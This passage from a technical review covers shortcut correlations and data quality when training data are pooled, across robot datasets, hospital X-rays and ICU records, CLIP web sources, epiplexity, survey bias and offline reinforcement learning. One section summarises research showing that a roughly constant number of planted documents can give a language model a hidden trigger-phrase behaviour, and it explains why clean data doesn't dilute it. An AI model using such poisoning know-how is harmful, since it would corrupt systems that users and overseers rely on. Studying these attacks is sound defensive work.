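With four equally common objects and four camera positions in each sub-dataset, $C$ is 8 bits and the result is 0.33. The formula doesn't include the number of episodes, so recording ten times as many in the same two laboratories doesn't change the result.

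Xing and colleagues give this formula only for two sub-datasets. The extension to $m$ equally large ones is this reference's own calculation. If none of them share any objects or camera positions, identifying the sub-dataset takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and this is now the mutual information. If each factor has an entropy of 2 bits within every sub-dataset, then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\log_2 m}{2\log_2 m + 4}.$$

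For other entropies, the 4 becomes twice the number of bits per factor.

| Separate sub-datasets | Mutual information, bits | Normalised, 2 bits per factor | Normalised, 4 bits per factor | Normalised, 8 bits per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Pooling more sources can therefore strengthen the shortcut, even though each source adds new objects and cameras. To keep the value at 0.33 with 16 sources, every source would need 8 bits per factor, or 256 equally common objects and 256 equally common camera positions.

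Diversity within the sub-datasets lowers the normalised value but leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the camera position reveals as much about the object as before while the total uncertainty about the object is greater. With one object per sub-dataset, a policy can fit the data perfectly using the camera position alone. If each sub-dataset has four objects, the camera position only narrows eight objects down to four, and the policy has to read the instruction to choose among them. Following the instruction then fits the data better than relying on the camera position. But no recorded episode shows one laboratory's objects from the other's camera position, so the training error doesn't determine what the policy will do in that case.

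The formula also leaves out how easily a learner picks up each factor. In OXE, the images differ more between sub-datasets than the instructions do. Xing and colleagues show that a linear model's first training steps favour whichever input varies more, just as gradient descent favoured the bowl over the cup when the bowl's position was given in larger numbers. They suggest this is why the policies relied on the scene instead of the instruction.

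### Building a link between sub-datasets

They tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts and in the instruction that describes its position. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and starting positions. The researchers then showed the robot one sub-dataset's positions from the other's angles.

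When the two camera ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies followed the camera and never succeeded in the swapped tests. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this behaviour and eventually led to some successes. The researchers saw this in all three models they tried, including $\pi_0$, which already had extensive training on robot data. The number of demonstrations per task stayed at 200, so the improvement came from the choice of angles. More starting positions also helped, except in a model that received no instructions, but each new position added another 200 demonstrations. Xing and colleagues chose the angles to cover the range in which behaviour changed, so the tests show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

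More variety can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, one model's success rate in new combinations fell to zero. If ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, the normalised mutual information described above is 0.46, and it rises to 1 when each task has its own viewpoint. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues also question the assumption that more diverse data is always better, considering tasks, robots and demonstrators separately.

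In a test with a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table each time. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on these recordings and tested it with the cameras swapped. People watched videos of the trials and gave a score of 1 if the robot clearly performed the task recorded from that camera in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

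| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With ten trials for each of the two swapped combinations, these rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The third object worked as a bridge by giving the policy examples in which the camera changed and the object didn't. If the third object makes up half of each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information between object and camera falls from 1 to 0.4. The tissue bag still appears only on the left, yet the scorers saw no shortcut behaviour, so a policy can drop a shortcut before the correlation is gone. The researchers don't compare this with adding the same number of demonstrations of the original two tasks, which by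 their theory would have made no difference.

The last row of the table shows a remedy for people who can't collect new recordings. An image-generation model redrew every frame as if the other camera had taken it. The researchers also cut objects out of the images and pasted them into the other sub-dataset's scenes, which reduced the shortcut behaviour too. They haven't tried either technique on all of OXE, where the computation required and the flaws in generated images would be larger concerns. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that naively mixing real and generated data can corrupt what the policy learns.

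Xing and colleagues also point to recent commercial policies, such as $\pi_{0.5}$ and Gemini Robotics, whose developers largely avoided OXE and collected their own data, fixing some factors and systematically varying others. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the developers also changed much else.

### Hospitals with the same diagnoses in different proportions

The shortcut can persist even if every source contains the same objects and the same cameras. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the normalised mutual information that falls to zero in this case, but the bound takes too little account of how often each object and camera appears. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal numbers of episodes, and both use a left and a right camera and have a banana and a watermelon. The first uses the left camera in 90% of its episodes and the banana in 90%, independently of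 each other, and the second uses each in 10%. In the pool, 82% of the episodes from the left camera involve the banana, and the normalised mutual information is 0.32, although the bound is zero.

Hospitals similarly differ in their proportions of ill and healthy patients, and an earlier example showed how pooling their chest X-rays can make the scanner a predictor of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues measured the consequences using four public collections of between 100,000 and 243,000 scans, with pneumonia rates from 1.3% to 6.8%. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. They tested both networks on new scans from both sources. These tests should have favoured the network trained on more data, since the other was trained on only one of the two sources.

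They divided the test scans into four groups, the ill and the healthy from each source, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the four. Adding the second source reduced this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When they cut the pooled data to the size of the original dataset, the share rose to 51%, so the extra volume had offset some of the harm.

Several results suggest that the networks used the source as a shortcut. A rule that labels every scan from the source with more disease "ill" and every other scan "healthy" is right for two of the four groups and wrong for the other two. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, adding the second source raised accuracy in the groups where this rule is right and lowered it in the other two. The source is also easy to recognise. A network given only an eight-by-eight-pixel patch from the centre of a scan identified which of the four collections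 the scan came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

Compton and colleagues then removed scans, mostly of healthy patients, until both sources had the same rate of disease. In 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second source had hurt, balancing raised worst-group accuracy compared with the unbalanced pool, but the balanced pool also beat the single source in only 33 of those. In 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second source had helped, balancing reversed some of the gain, probably because it discarded data. Balancing reduced the share of harmful additions from 43% to 27%, and to 16% when the researchers kept the dataset's size fixed.

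Whether the shortcut is harmful depends on how performance is measured. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 20% of the patients scanned at hospital A and 5% at hospital B have pneumonia, and that a certain shadow is ten times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A patient with the shadow then has a 71% chance of pneumonia at A and a 34% chance at B. A network that recognises the hospital can classify such a patient as ill at A and healthy at B, which minimises total errors as long as the rates stay the same. But it will miss every ill patient at B who has no clearer sign than the shadow, so average accuracy improves while accuracy for ill patients at B gets worse. Compton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pooling two hospitals improved average accuracy. If an outbreak raised the rate at B, relying on the hospital could hurt average accuracy too.

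The networks' cut-off between "ill" and "healthy" also matters. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16. A lower cut-off would have identified more of the ill patients but also produced more false alarms, and it might have changed how often the second source did harm.

### Choosing which hospital to add

A narrower question is whether a hospital that wants a model for its own patients can improve the model's predictions by adding another hospital's records. Shen and colleagues studied this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each to train models that predict deaths. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

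Adding the records of hospital 443 (the database identifies hospitals by number) raised the AUC of a simple model at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Sometimes another hospital's records were better than a hospital's own. For patients at hospital 73, a model trained only on records from hospital 199 had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's records. A likely reason is that only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, so its 1,500 records would contain about 28 deaths. At most of the other hospitals, 5% to 10% of patients died, so the same number of records would contain 75 to 150 deaths. The smaller sampling error may have outweighed the mismatch between the two hospitals.

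To choose among hospitals, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the pair as similar if the classifier did poorly. For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The paper's text attributes both results to the least similar hospitals, evidently by mistake.) Adding a mixture of records from all the other hospitals left the AUC at 0.842. The classifier's score is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the change in AUC across all pairs of hospitals was −0.30. The best choice may also depend on the model, since with a neural network, adding even the three least similar hospitals helped slightly for hospital 443.

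The effects on subgroups of patients were inconsistent. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-off subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Each hospital's test set had only 400 patients, so these figures may depend on a few patients.

Comparisons like these measure the effect of adding a whole hospital, but they can't show which of its characteristics caused the effect, because hospitals differ in their patients, treatments, equipment and record-keeping at once. Shen and colleagues found no significant correlation between a drop in performance and differences in patients' age, sex, race or death rates. Those differences could still be causes, since several could act together or cancel out. Compton and colleagues narrowed the possible causes by holding the size of the dataset or the rate of disease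 constant, but their sources still differed in how the labels had been produced. The robot experiment with the third object gives clearer evidence about a cause because the researchers decided which camera recorded which object.

### Mixing sources from the web

Pooling can also lose an advantage that one source had, even without creating any new correlation. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found this with CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images and can then sort images into categories by name. They trained models on six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They tested the models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and on variants of it, such as sketches or objects in unusual positions.

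No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and models trained on Reddit images were the most robust to unusual positions. On a suitably scaled plot of accuracy on sketches against accuracy on standard photographs, models trained on one source lie close to a straight line. More data from the same source moves a model along its line, so both accuracies rise. A different source can put the model on a different line, with higher accuracy on sketches for the same accuracy on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues call this advantage effective robustness.

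Researchers mixed images from Flickr with images from LAION, a collection drawn from across the web. Models trained on 7.5 million images from each source fell on a line between the lines for the two sources alone, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million available images doubled the size of the dataset but left the line almost unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a linear model, in which training amounts to averaging the examples. Give each accuracy a score, the number $z$ for which a standard normal variable falls below $z$ with that probability, so that 84% has a score of 1. Up to a common factor that grows with the amount of data, let source $i$ lead to a score of $a_i$ on photographs and $b_i$ on sketches. The slope of its line is $b_i/a_i$. If a share $w$ of the pool comes from source 1, the slope for the pool is

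$$\frac{w\,b_1+(1-w)\,b_2}{w\,a_1+(1-w)\,a_2},$$

which always lies between the other two slopes when the scores are positive. Suppose $a_1 = 0.8$ and $b_1 = 0.4$, while $a_2 = 0.6$ and $b_2 = 0.54$. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.9, and an equal mixture has a slope of 0.67. Among models that are 84% accurate on photographs, those from source 1 get 69% of the sketches right, those from the mixture 75% and those from source 2 82%.

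This result only compares models with the same accuracy on photographs. If the mixture is large enough to raise its model's accuracy on photographs to 93%, a score of 1.5, that model will get about 84% of the sketches right. That is more than the model from source 2, even though the line for source 2 is better. Pooling can therefore dilute robustness and still raise accuracy on every test. Most of the experiments used at most 15 million images, while OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the lines would stay the same at that scale, citing earlier evidence that they don't depend on the amount of data.

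They recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones. If a model has several uses, though, the best source for one use may be poor for another, so someone has to decide how much each use matters.

### When clean data doesn't dilute a harmful pattern

In the CLIP experiments, the effect of a source depended on its share of the pool, but data poisoning attacks on language models seem to depend on the number of harmful documents. In these attacks, somebody plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour, such as one that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies of attacks on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of documents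 was enough as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the share of harmful text needed fell by a factor of about 40. They found the same pattern when poisoning fine-tuning data.

The models grew along with the data, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and a larger model may learn more from each document. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of data size, though the researchers also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data in smaller experiments.

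A plausible explanation is that ordinary documents contain no counterexamples. In the gauge example, every car had a gauge, so adding cars with working gauges changed how often the gauge was right, and so how much weight the learner gave it. But suppose a trigger phrase appears only in several hundred planted documents, and the harmful behaviour follows it every time. Adding a billion documents without the phrase doesn't change what follows it, so a model that predicts text well should still learn the connection. The new data would weaken that connection only if it included the phrase followed by ordinary text.

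The same reasoning applies to accidental patterns in pooled data. If a mark appears on X-rays from only one hospital, adding scans from other hospitals doesn't change the disease rate among patients whose scans have the mark. That rate would change if the pool also included scans with the same mark from a hospital with a different disease rate.

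## Measuring structure from the dataset alone

Xing and colleagues could measure how much a camera's position revealed about a robot's task because they had already decided the position was irrelevant. Most people who assemble datasets can't list every irrelevant factor in advance, and testing a policy on real robots or a diagnostic model in a new hospital is slow and expensive. A score computed from the training data alone would be much more convenient. Researchers have proposed several, and the brake-pressure gauge is a useful test of them. If a score separates helpful from misleading structure, it should get worse when somebody adds the gauge's readings to a car's training data and the gauge will later fail.

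### Epiplexity: learnable structure and leftover randomness

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The definition starts from the problem of describing a dataset in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the data encoded using that program. An outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode, so better predictions shorten the encoded data.

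For example, describing a million tosses of a fair coin takes a very short program and a million bits of data. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a slightly longer program that includes this figure cuts the data to about 469,000 bits. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the data by more bits than it adds to the program.

Let $X$ be the whole dataset, $|P|$ the length of a program in bits, and $\mathcal P_T$ the set of programs that run within a time limit $T$. The best program is

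$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

The length of the program $P^*$ is the epiplexity, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$. The expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)=\mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, which is the randomness left after the program's predictions.

The time limit matters because some data are simple only for someone with enormous computing power. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. Anyone who could try every key would find a short description of the string, but no efficient program can predict the digits. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

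In another experiment, language models were trained to predict a row of zeros and ones after 48 steps of a cellular automaton, which changes the row at each step according to a fixed rule. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so the data had little structure and little randomness. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data counted as entirely random. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates a lot of learnable structure and some randomness. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the process that generates the data doesn't determine the epiplexity.

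### Reading epiplexity off a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would overstate what it has learned, since a large network may learn little. They instead estimate the information it has absorbed from how its loss falls during training:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big].$$

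Here $Z_i$ is a training example, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that example, and $P_M$ is the final network. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

Suppose a network's loss starts at 5 bits per token and ends at 3. If it falls steadily over a million tokens, the area between the loss curve and the final loss is a million bits. If it falls steadily to 3 over the first thousand tokens and stays there, the area is a thousand bits. Both datasets give the same final loss, but the network had far more to learn from the first. If the loss stays at 5 throughout, the area is zero.

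This estimate is a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the difference need not be a bound. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a "student" network trains on examples generated by a "teacher" network. They count the bits needed to specify those examples to someone who already has the student. The stricter method is typically two to ten times slower. The simple estimate was usually several times larger, but the two correlated well across the datasets they tried. Both methods require tuning the network's size and the length of training to find the shortest total description within the limit on computation.

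### Does more structure mean better transfer?

The most controlled evidence comes from chess. One network trained on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another trained on the same games with the final position first. Putting the position first makes the data harder to predict, because the network has to work out how the game might have reached that position. With enough computing power, the position-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two networks were equally good at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the position-first network was significantly better at judging which player was ahead.

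Since the games were identical, a difference in the amount of data can't explain this result. But both new tasks start from a board position, as the position-first games do, so the network trained on those games may have benefited from practice with the format. Two orderings are also too few to establish a correlation.

Finzi and colleagues also examined an existing algorithm that chooses training text while a language model learns, favouring parts of the collection where the loss is falling fastest. Models trained this way had done better than models trained on an ordinary sample, both on seven tasks and on two other text collections, and the estimated epiplexity of their data was also higher. This is again a single comparison, and choosing text with a falling loss comes close to maximising the estimate directly.

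Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. Randomness made up over 99% of the images' information. They suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. The comparison depends partly on how the images are encoded into tokens, since a different encoding raised their epiplexity considerably.

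A high epiplexity score doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", and that structure may have nothing to do with what the user needs. The sum over the training curve includes every improvement in prediction, even those that come from misleading features.

Conditional epiplexity is the relevant measure for the gauge because it counts only the structure needed to predict the driver's action from the other variables. As the discussion of compression showed, the best program for a long recording will use the gauge. Using it may raise conditional epiplexity slightly and lowers time-bounded entropy, but neither change indicates that the gauge is misleading the learner.

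Misleading structure can also make up a large part of the score. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 scans from each of 1,000 hospitals, every hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable mark, and the hospitals have different disease rates. Storing each rate as precisely as 1,000 scans justify takes about five bits, so the rates add about 5,000 bits to the program, and recognising the marks adds more. Adding hospitals to the pool then raises the epiplexity and also gives the network more opportunities to diagnose patients by their scanner.

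Epiplexity also usually rises as a dataset grows, even if the new data are of the same kind. When loss falls as $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens, Finzi and colleagues derive a limiting epiplexity proportional to $D^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0.25$, doubling the data multiplies this limiting value by about 1.7. The mismatch between training and use can stay the same as the data grow.

Whether a large area under the curve is desirable depends on what researchers are comparing. Finzi and colleagues discuss a similar measure called surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2020 for judging how well a pretrained network prepares a learner for a given task. For this measure, a smaller area is better because the learner needs less additional information to master the task.

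### When the sample misrepresents the population

Another approach measures how much the recorded cases differ from all the cases of interest. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the simplest use of a dataset, which is estimating a population's average from the average of the recorded cases.

Let $G_j$ be the value for person $j$ in a population of $N$ people, and let $R_j$ be 1 if the dataset includes that person and 0 if not. If the dataset includes $n$ people, the sampling rate is $f=n/N$. The average of the recorded values is the population average of $R_jG_j$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

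$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \underbrace{\rho_{R,G}}_{\text{quality}}\times\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}}_{\text{quantity}}\times\underbrace{\sigma_G}_{\text{difficulty}}.$$

The quality term is the correlation between a person's value and whether the dataset includes that person. Suppose five of ten people have had a vaccine, and a survey reaches four people, three of them vaccinated. The survey's estimate is 0.75 and the true share is 0.5, so the error is 0.25. This equals the product of the correlation (0.408), the quantity term (1.225) and the standard deviation (0.5).

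With random sampling, $\rho^2$ averages $1/(N-1)$, so it is tiny in a large population. If people select themselves, $\rho$ need not shrink as the population grows. Meng uses this to calculate an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.05, even data on half the population is worth no more than a random sample of 400 people. Meng estimates that in the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey was about −0.005. With this correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are also worth a random sample of about 400.

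### A survey of 250,000 people worth fewer than ten

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied Meng's formula to three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. It compared their answers with the count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

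| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 |

The usual formula gives a survey of 250,000 people a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, but the largest survey's estimate was off by 17. Bradley and colleagues calculate that its effective sample size fell below ten in April 2021. This is plausible, because when half the population has had a vaccine, a random sample of nine people has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.25/9}$, or about 17 percentage points.

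The correlation behind this error was small. Assuming the United States had 250 million adults, about one in a thousand answered each week, so the quantity term is about 31.6. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a correlation of 0.011 produces an error of 17 points. In a random sample, the typical correlation would be about 0.00006.

Part of the error came from who answered. In one week's Delphi–Facebook data, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The survey's statisticians hadn't adjusted for education or race. But the Census Household Pulse adjusted for both and was still off by more than ten points in late May. The smallest survey recruited its panel from a random sample of addresses and gave internet access to members who lacked it. Its estimates matched the CDC's figures within their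 stated uncertainty in 10 of 11 rounds.

Bradley and colleagues could calculate the correlation only because the CDC had counted the doses independently. As Meng points out, everyone in a sample has $R_j=1$, so the sample alone contains no direct information about how $R$ varies with $G$. Knowing the sampling rate narrows the possible values of the correlation, but usually not enough to be useful. An estimate from an earlier survey can help, but using it assumes that people respond to the new survey in much the same way.

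The formula applies to machine learning if $G_j$ is a fixed model's loss on case $j$. It then gives the gap between the model's average loss on the recorded cases and its average loss on all the cases the user cares about. For the brake-light network, those cases would include pedestrians in the road while the light is off. The network's loss is high on these cases and the recordings contain almost none of them, so inclusion in the data correlates with low loss. Computing this correlation requires examples from outside the recordings. The formula also assumes that each recorded case has the right value, so it doesn't cover a case whose correct answer has since changed.

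Meng also insists that data quality is always relative to a particular study. The correlation depends on $G$, so the same survey can be accurate about one question and badly wrong about another. Each model likewise has its own correlation, so a dataset has no single quality score even when the population is fixed.

### Coverage and quality of logged behaviour

For offline reinforcement learning, Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose two measures that come directly from the log. Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return of the recorded episodes, rescaled so that one can compare different tasks. State–action coverage (SACo) is

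$$\text{SACo}(D)=\frac{u_{s,a}(D)}{u_{s,a}(D_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $u_{s,a}$ counts the distinct pairs of a state and an action. The reference dataset $D_{\text{ref}}$ has the same size and comes from the same task. They use a replay dataset for this, a record of what a learner did during ordinary training.

Suppose a small maze has 25 positions with four possible actions in each, which makes 100 position-action pairs. An expert's log might contain 20 of them and the reference log 80, so the expert log's SACo is 20/80, or 0.25. Recording the expert for ten times as long adds no new pairs if the expert always takes the same route, so SACo is a better guide than the number of steps to how much of the maze the log covers.

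Schweighofer and colleagues trained offline algorithms 6,750 times on logs from six environments. Deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action without staying close to the log, needed high coverage to find a good policy. Methods that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour did well if the log had high quality, high coverage or an intermediate mix of the two. Behavioural cloning was competitive with the best offline methods when quality was high. We would expect this pattern from extrapolation error.

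In later experiments too, the value of coverage depended on the learner. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that deep Q-networks needed coverage even when the log contained plenty of high-reward behaviour. CQL, a pessimistic method, learned well from such logs without coverage, and adding it did not substantially improve performance.

How well coverage and quality predict performance also depends on the task. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which deals with very large populations of interacting agents, coverage correlated strongly with performance. Trajectory quality was a weaker predictor except at the extremes, such as expert or fully random logs. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that coverage also mattered more than quality in factory scheduling, even with random solutions as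 training data. Its explanation is specific to scheduling, where the rewards add up exactly to the goal and all episodes have the same length.

Neither measure shows whether an action appears in the states where it is needed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that random behaviour covers the possible actions very well, but only in the states it reaches. In a large maze, a log of random walks might contain every action near the entrance and none near the exit.

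SACo also depends on how the states are described. If the description includes a random number that never repeats, every step produces a new state-action pair, so any two logs of the same size have equal coverage. The same happens with camera images, which are almost never identical. Whoever computes SACo therefore has to group similar states before counting, and so has to decide which differences matter. If the grouping treats the brake light as part of the state, a log can gain coverage merely because the light turns on and off.

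Trajectory quality is no better at detecting misleading structure, because it depends entirely on the recorded rewards. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a pessimistic algorithm learned useful behaviour from logs with reversed rewards. Trajectory quality computed from those rewards would have been low for the best hopping.

### Consistent demonstrators and noisy surroundings

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define the quality of demonstrations by what happens to the policy trained on them. Write $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy, $\pi_A$ for the policy that algorithm $A$ learns from dataset $D$, and $\rho_\pi$ for the distribution of states that a policy visits. The quality is

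$$Q(D;\pi_E,A)=-D_f\big(\rho_{\pi_A},\rho_{\pi_E}\big),$$

where $D_f$ measures the difference between two distributions. A dataset is good if the learned policy stays in situations like the demonstrator's. Strictly, nobody can compute this score from the dataset alone, since it requires running the policy or simulating what it would do. But the definition leads to two properties of demonstrations that one can try to estimate.

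One is action divergence, the difference between the demonstrator's actions and the learned policy's actions in the same state. Belkhale and colleagues prove that, over $H$ steps,

$$D_{KL}(\rho_{\pi_A},\rho_{\pi_E})\le\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho^t_{\pi_A}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_A(\cdot\mid s),\pi_E(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

Early divergence counts most. On a 100-step task, divergence at the first step has 100 times the weight of divergence at the last. The states in the formula come from the learned policy's own attempts, which was also an obstacle in the analysis of cloning.

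The demonstrator can reduce action divergence by behaving consistently. Suppose one person steers around a tree on the left and another on the right. A policy that predicts the average action will steer into the tree, but one that can represent both options may choose either safely. Whether the inconsistency is harmful therefore depends on the learner. Unnecessary pauses also make a demonstrator harder to copy.

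The other property is transition diversity, the variation in what happens after the same action in the same state. Some variation exposes the demonstrator to situations that the robot may encounter later, but too much spreads a small dataset thinly. Belkhale and colleagues derive a bound on how often the robot's next state will be close to a recorded one. If the noise in a six-dimensional state doubles, keeping the same guarantee can require 64 ($2^6$) times as many samples.

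In experiments with robot data, a greater variety of states didn't always come with a higher success rate. In several datasets recorded by people, performance was often worse when actions were less consistent. These findings are a reason not to collect variety indiscriminately, but they don't show that consistency can be used to detect misleading features, since a misleading feature can make the demonstrator look more consistent.

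The same problem affects mutual information, which roboticists have recently begun to use for curating demonstrations. The mutual information between states and actions is $I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$, so it is high when the demonstrator's actions vary overall but are predictable from the state, both of which are sensible requirements. The next table compares the scores for the gauge example with the errors in use calculated earlier.

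| Quantity | Without the gauge | With the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance in the driver's action | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mutual information between inputs and action, bits | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| Error in use if the gauge works | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Error in use if the gauge replays old readings | 1.0 | 3.08 |

Adding the gauge makes the driver's actions look five times as consistent and more than triples the mutual information. Both increases correctly reflect that the recordings have become easier to imitate. But if the gauge later fails, the learner's error in use triples.

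### Where a log branches

According to an informal argument from 2026, the connection between good and bad behaviour matters more than coverage, and coverage does not capture it. On this view, a log in which someone starts on the expert's path and then leaves it is more useful than separate logs of an expert and of random behaviour, because the departures show a learner which actions to avoid.

The argument starts from a standard formula for the gap between the expert's policy $\pi^*$ and the learner's policy $\pi$:

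$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and $d^{\pi^*}$ is the discounted distribution of states and actions on the expert's trips. Calculating this average from a mixed log requires weighting each step by the ratio of its frequency under the expert to its frequency in the log. If expert behaviour makes up a small share $\beta$ of the log and hardly overlaps with the rest, expert steps get a weight of about $1/\beta$ and all others a weight near zero.

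The next part of the argument is to divide the steps by what follows them. If an expert step leads to a state $s'$ and a poor action $a'$ follows, the next value $Q^\pi(s',a')$ may be very low. According to the argument, most of the signal comes from these departures and from steps that stay on the expert's path.

The formula doesn't support this conclusion. One can write the quantity that the argument averages for each pair of steps as

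$$r+\gamma Q^\pi(s',a')-V^\pi(s)=\big[r+\gamma V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)\big]+\gamma\big[Q^\pi(s',a')-V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Only the last bracket depends on the next action, and it averages to zero over the policy's actions by the definition of $V^\pi$, so the good and bad branches cancel. Suppose the policy takes a good action worth 10 with probability 0.1 and a bad one worth 0 otherwise, so the state is worth 1. The good action is 9 better than average and the bad one is 1 worse, so their weighted sum is $0.1\times9-0.9\times1=0$. The argument also assumes that good actions are rare in the log, in which case the good action, not the departure, has the large difference.

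The derivation also assumes that the policy that produced the log is the learner's policy. This is true of a clone, but a clone copies bad actions instead of learning to avoid them. The formula is also based on the expert's trips, so it gives almost no weight to steps that start off the expert's path. Recoveries would then be nearly worthless, but a robot needs to recover on its own, and Huang and colleagues' robots learned how to return to the expert's states from aimless play and failed attempts.

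Another version of the formula fits the intuition better:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[V^{\pi^*}(s)-Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big].$$

This measure adds up what the learner loses whenever its action is worse than the expert's, including in states that only the learner reaches. It shows why evidence about costly mistakes would be valuable, but not how much any particular recording would improve a learner.

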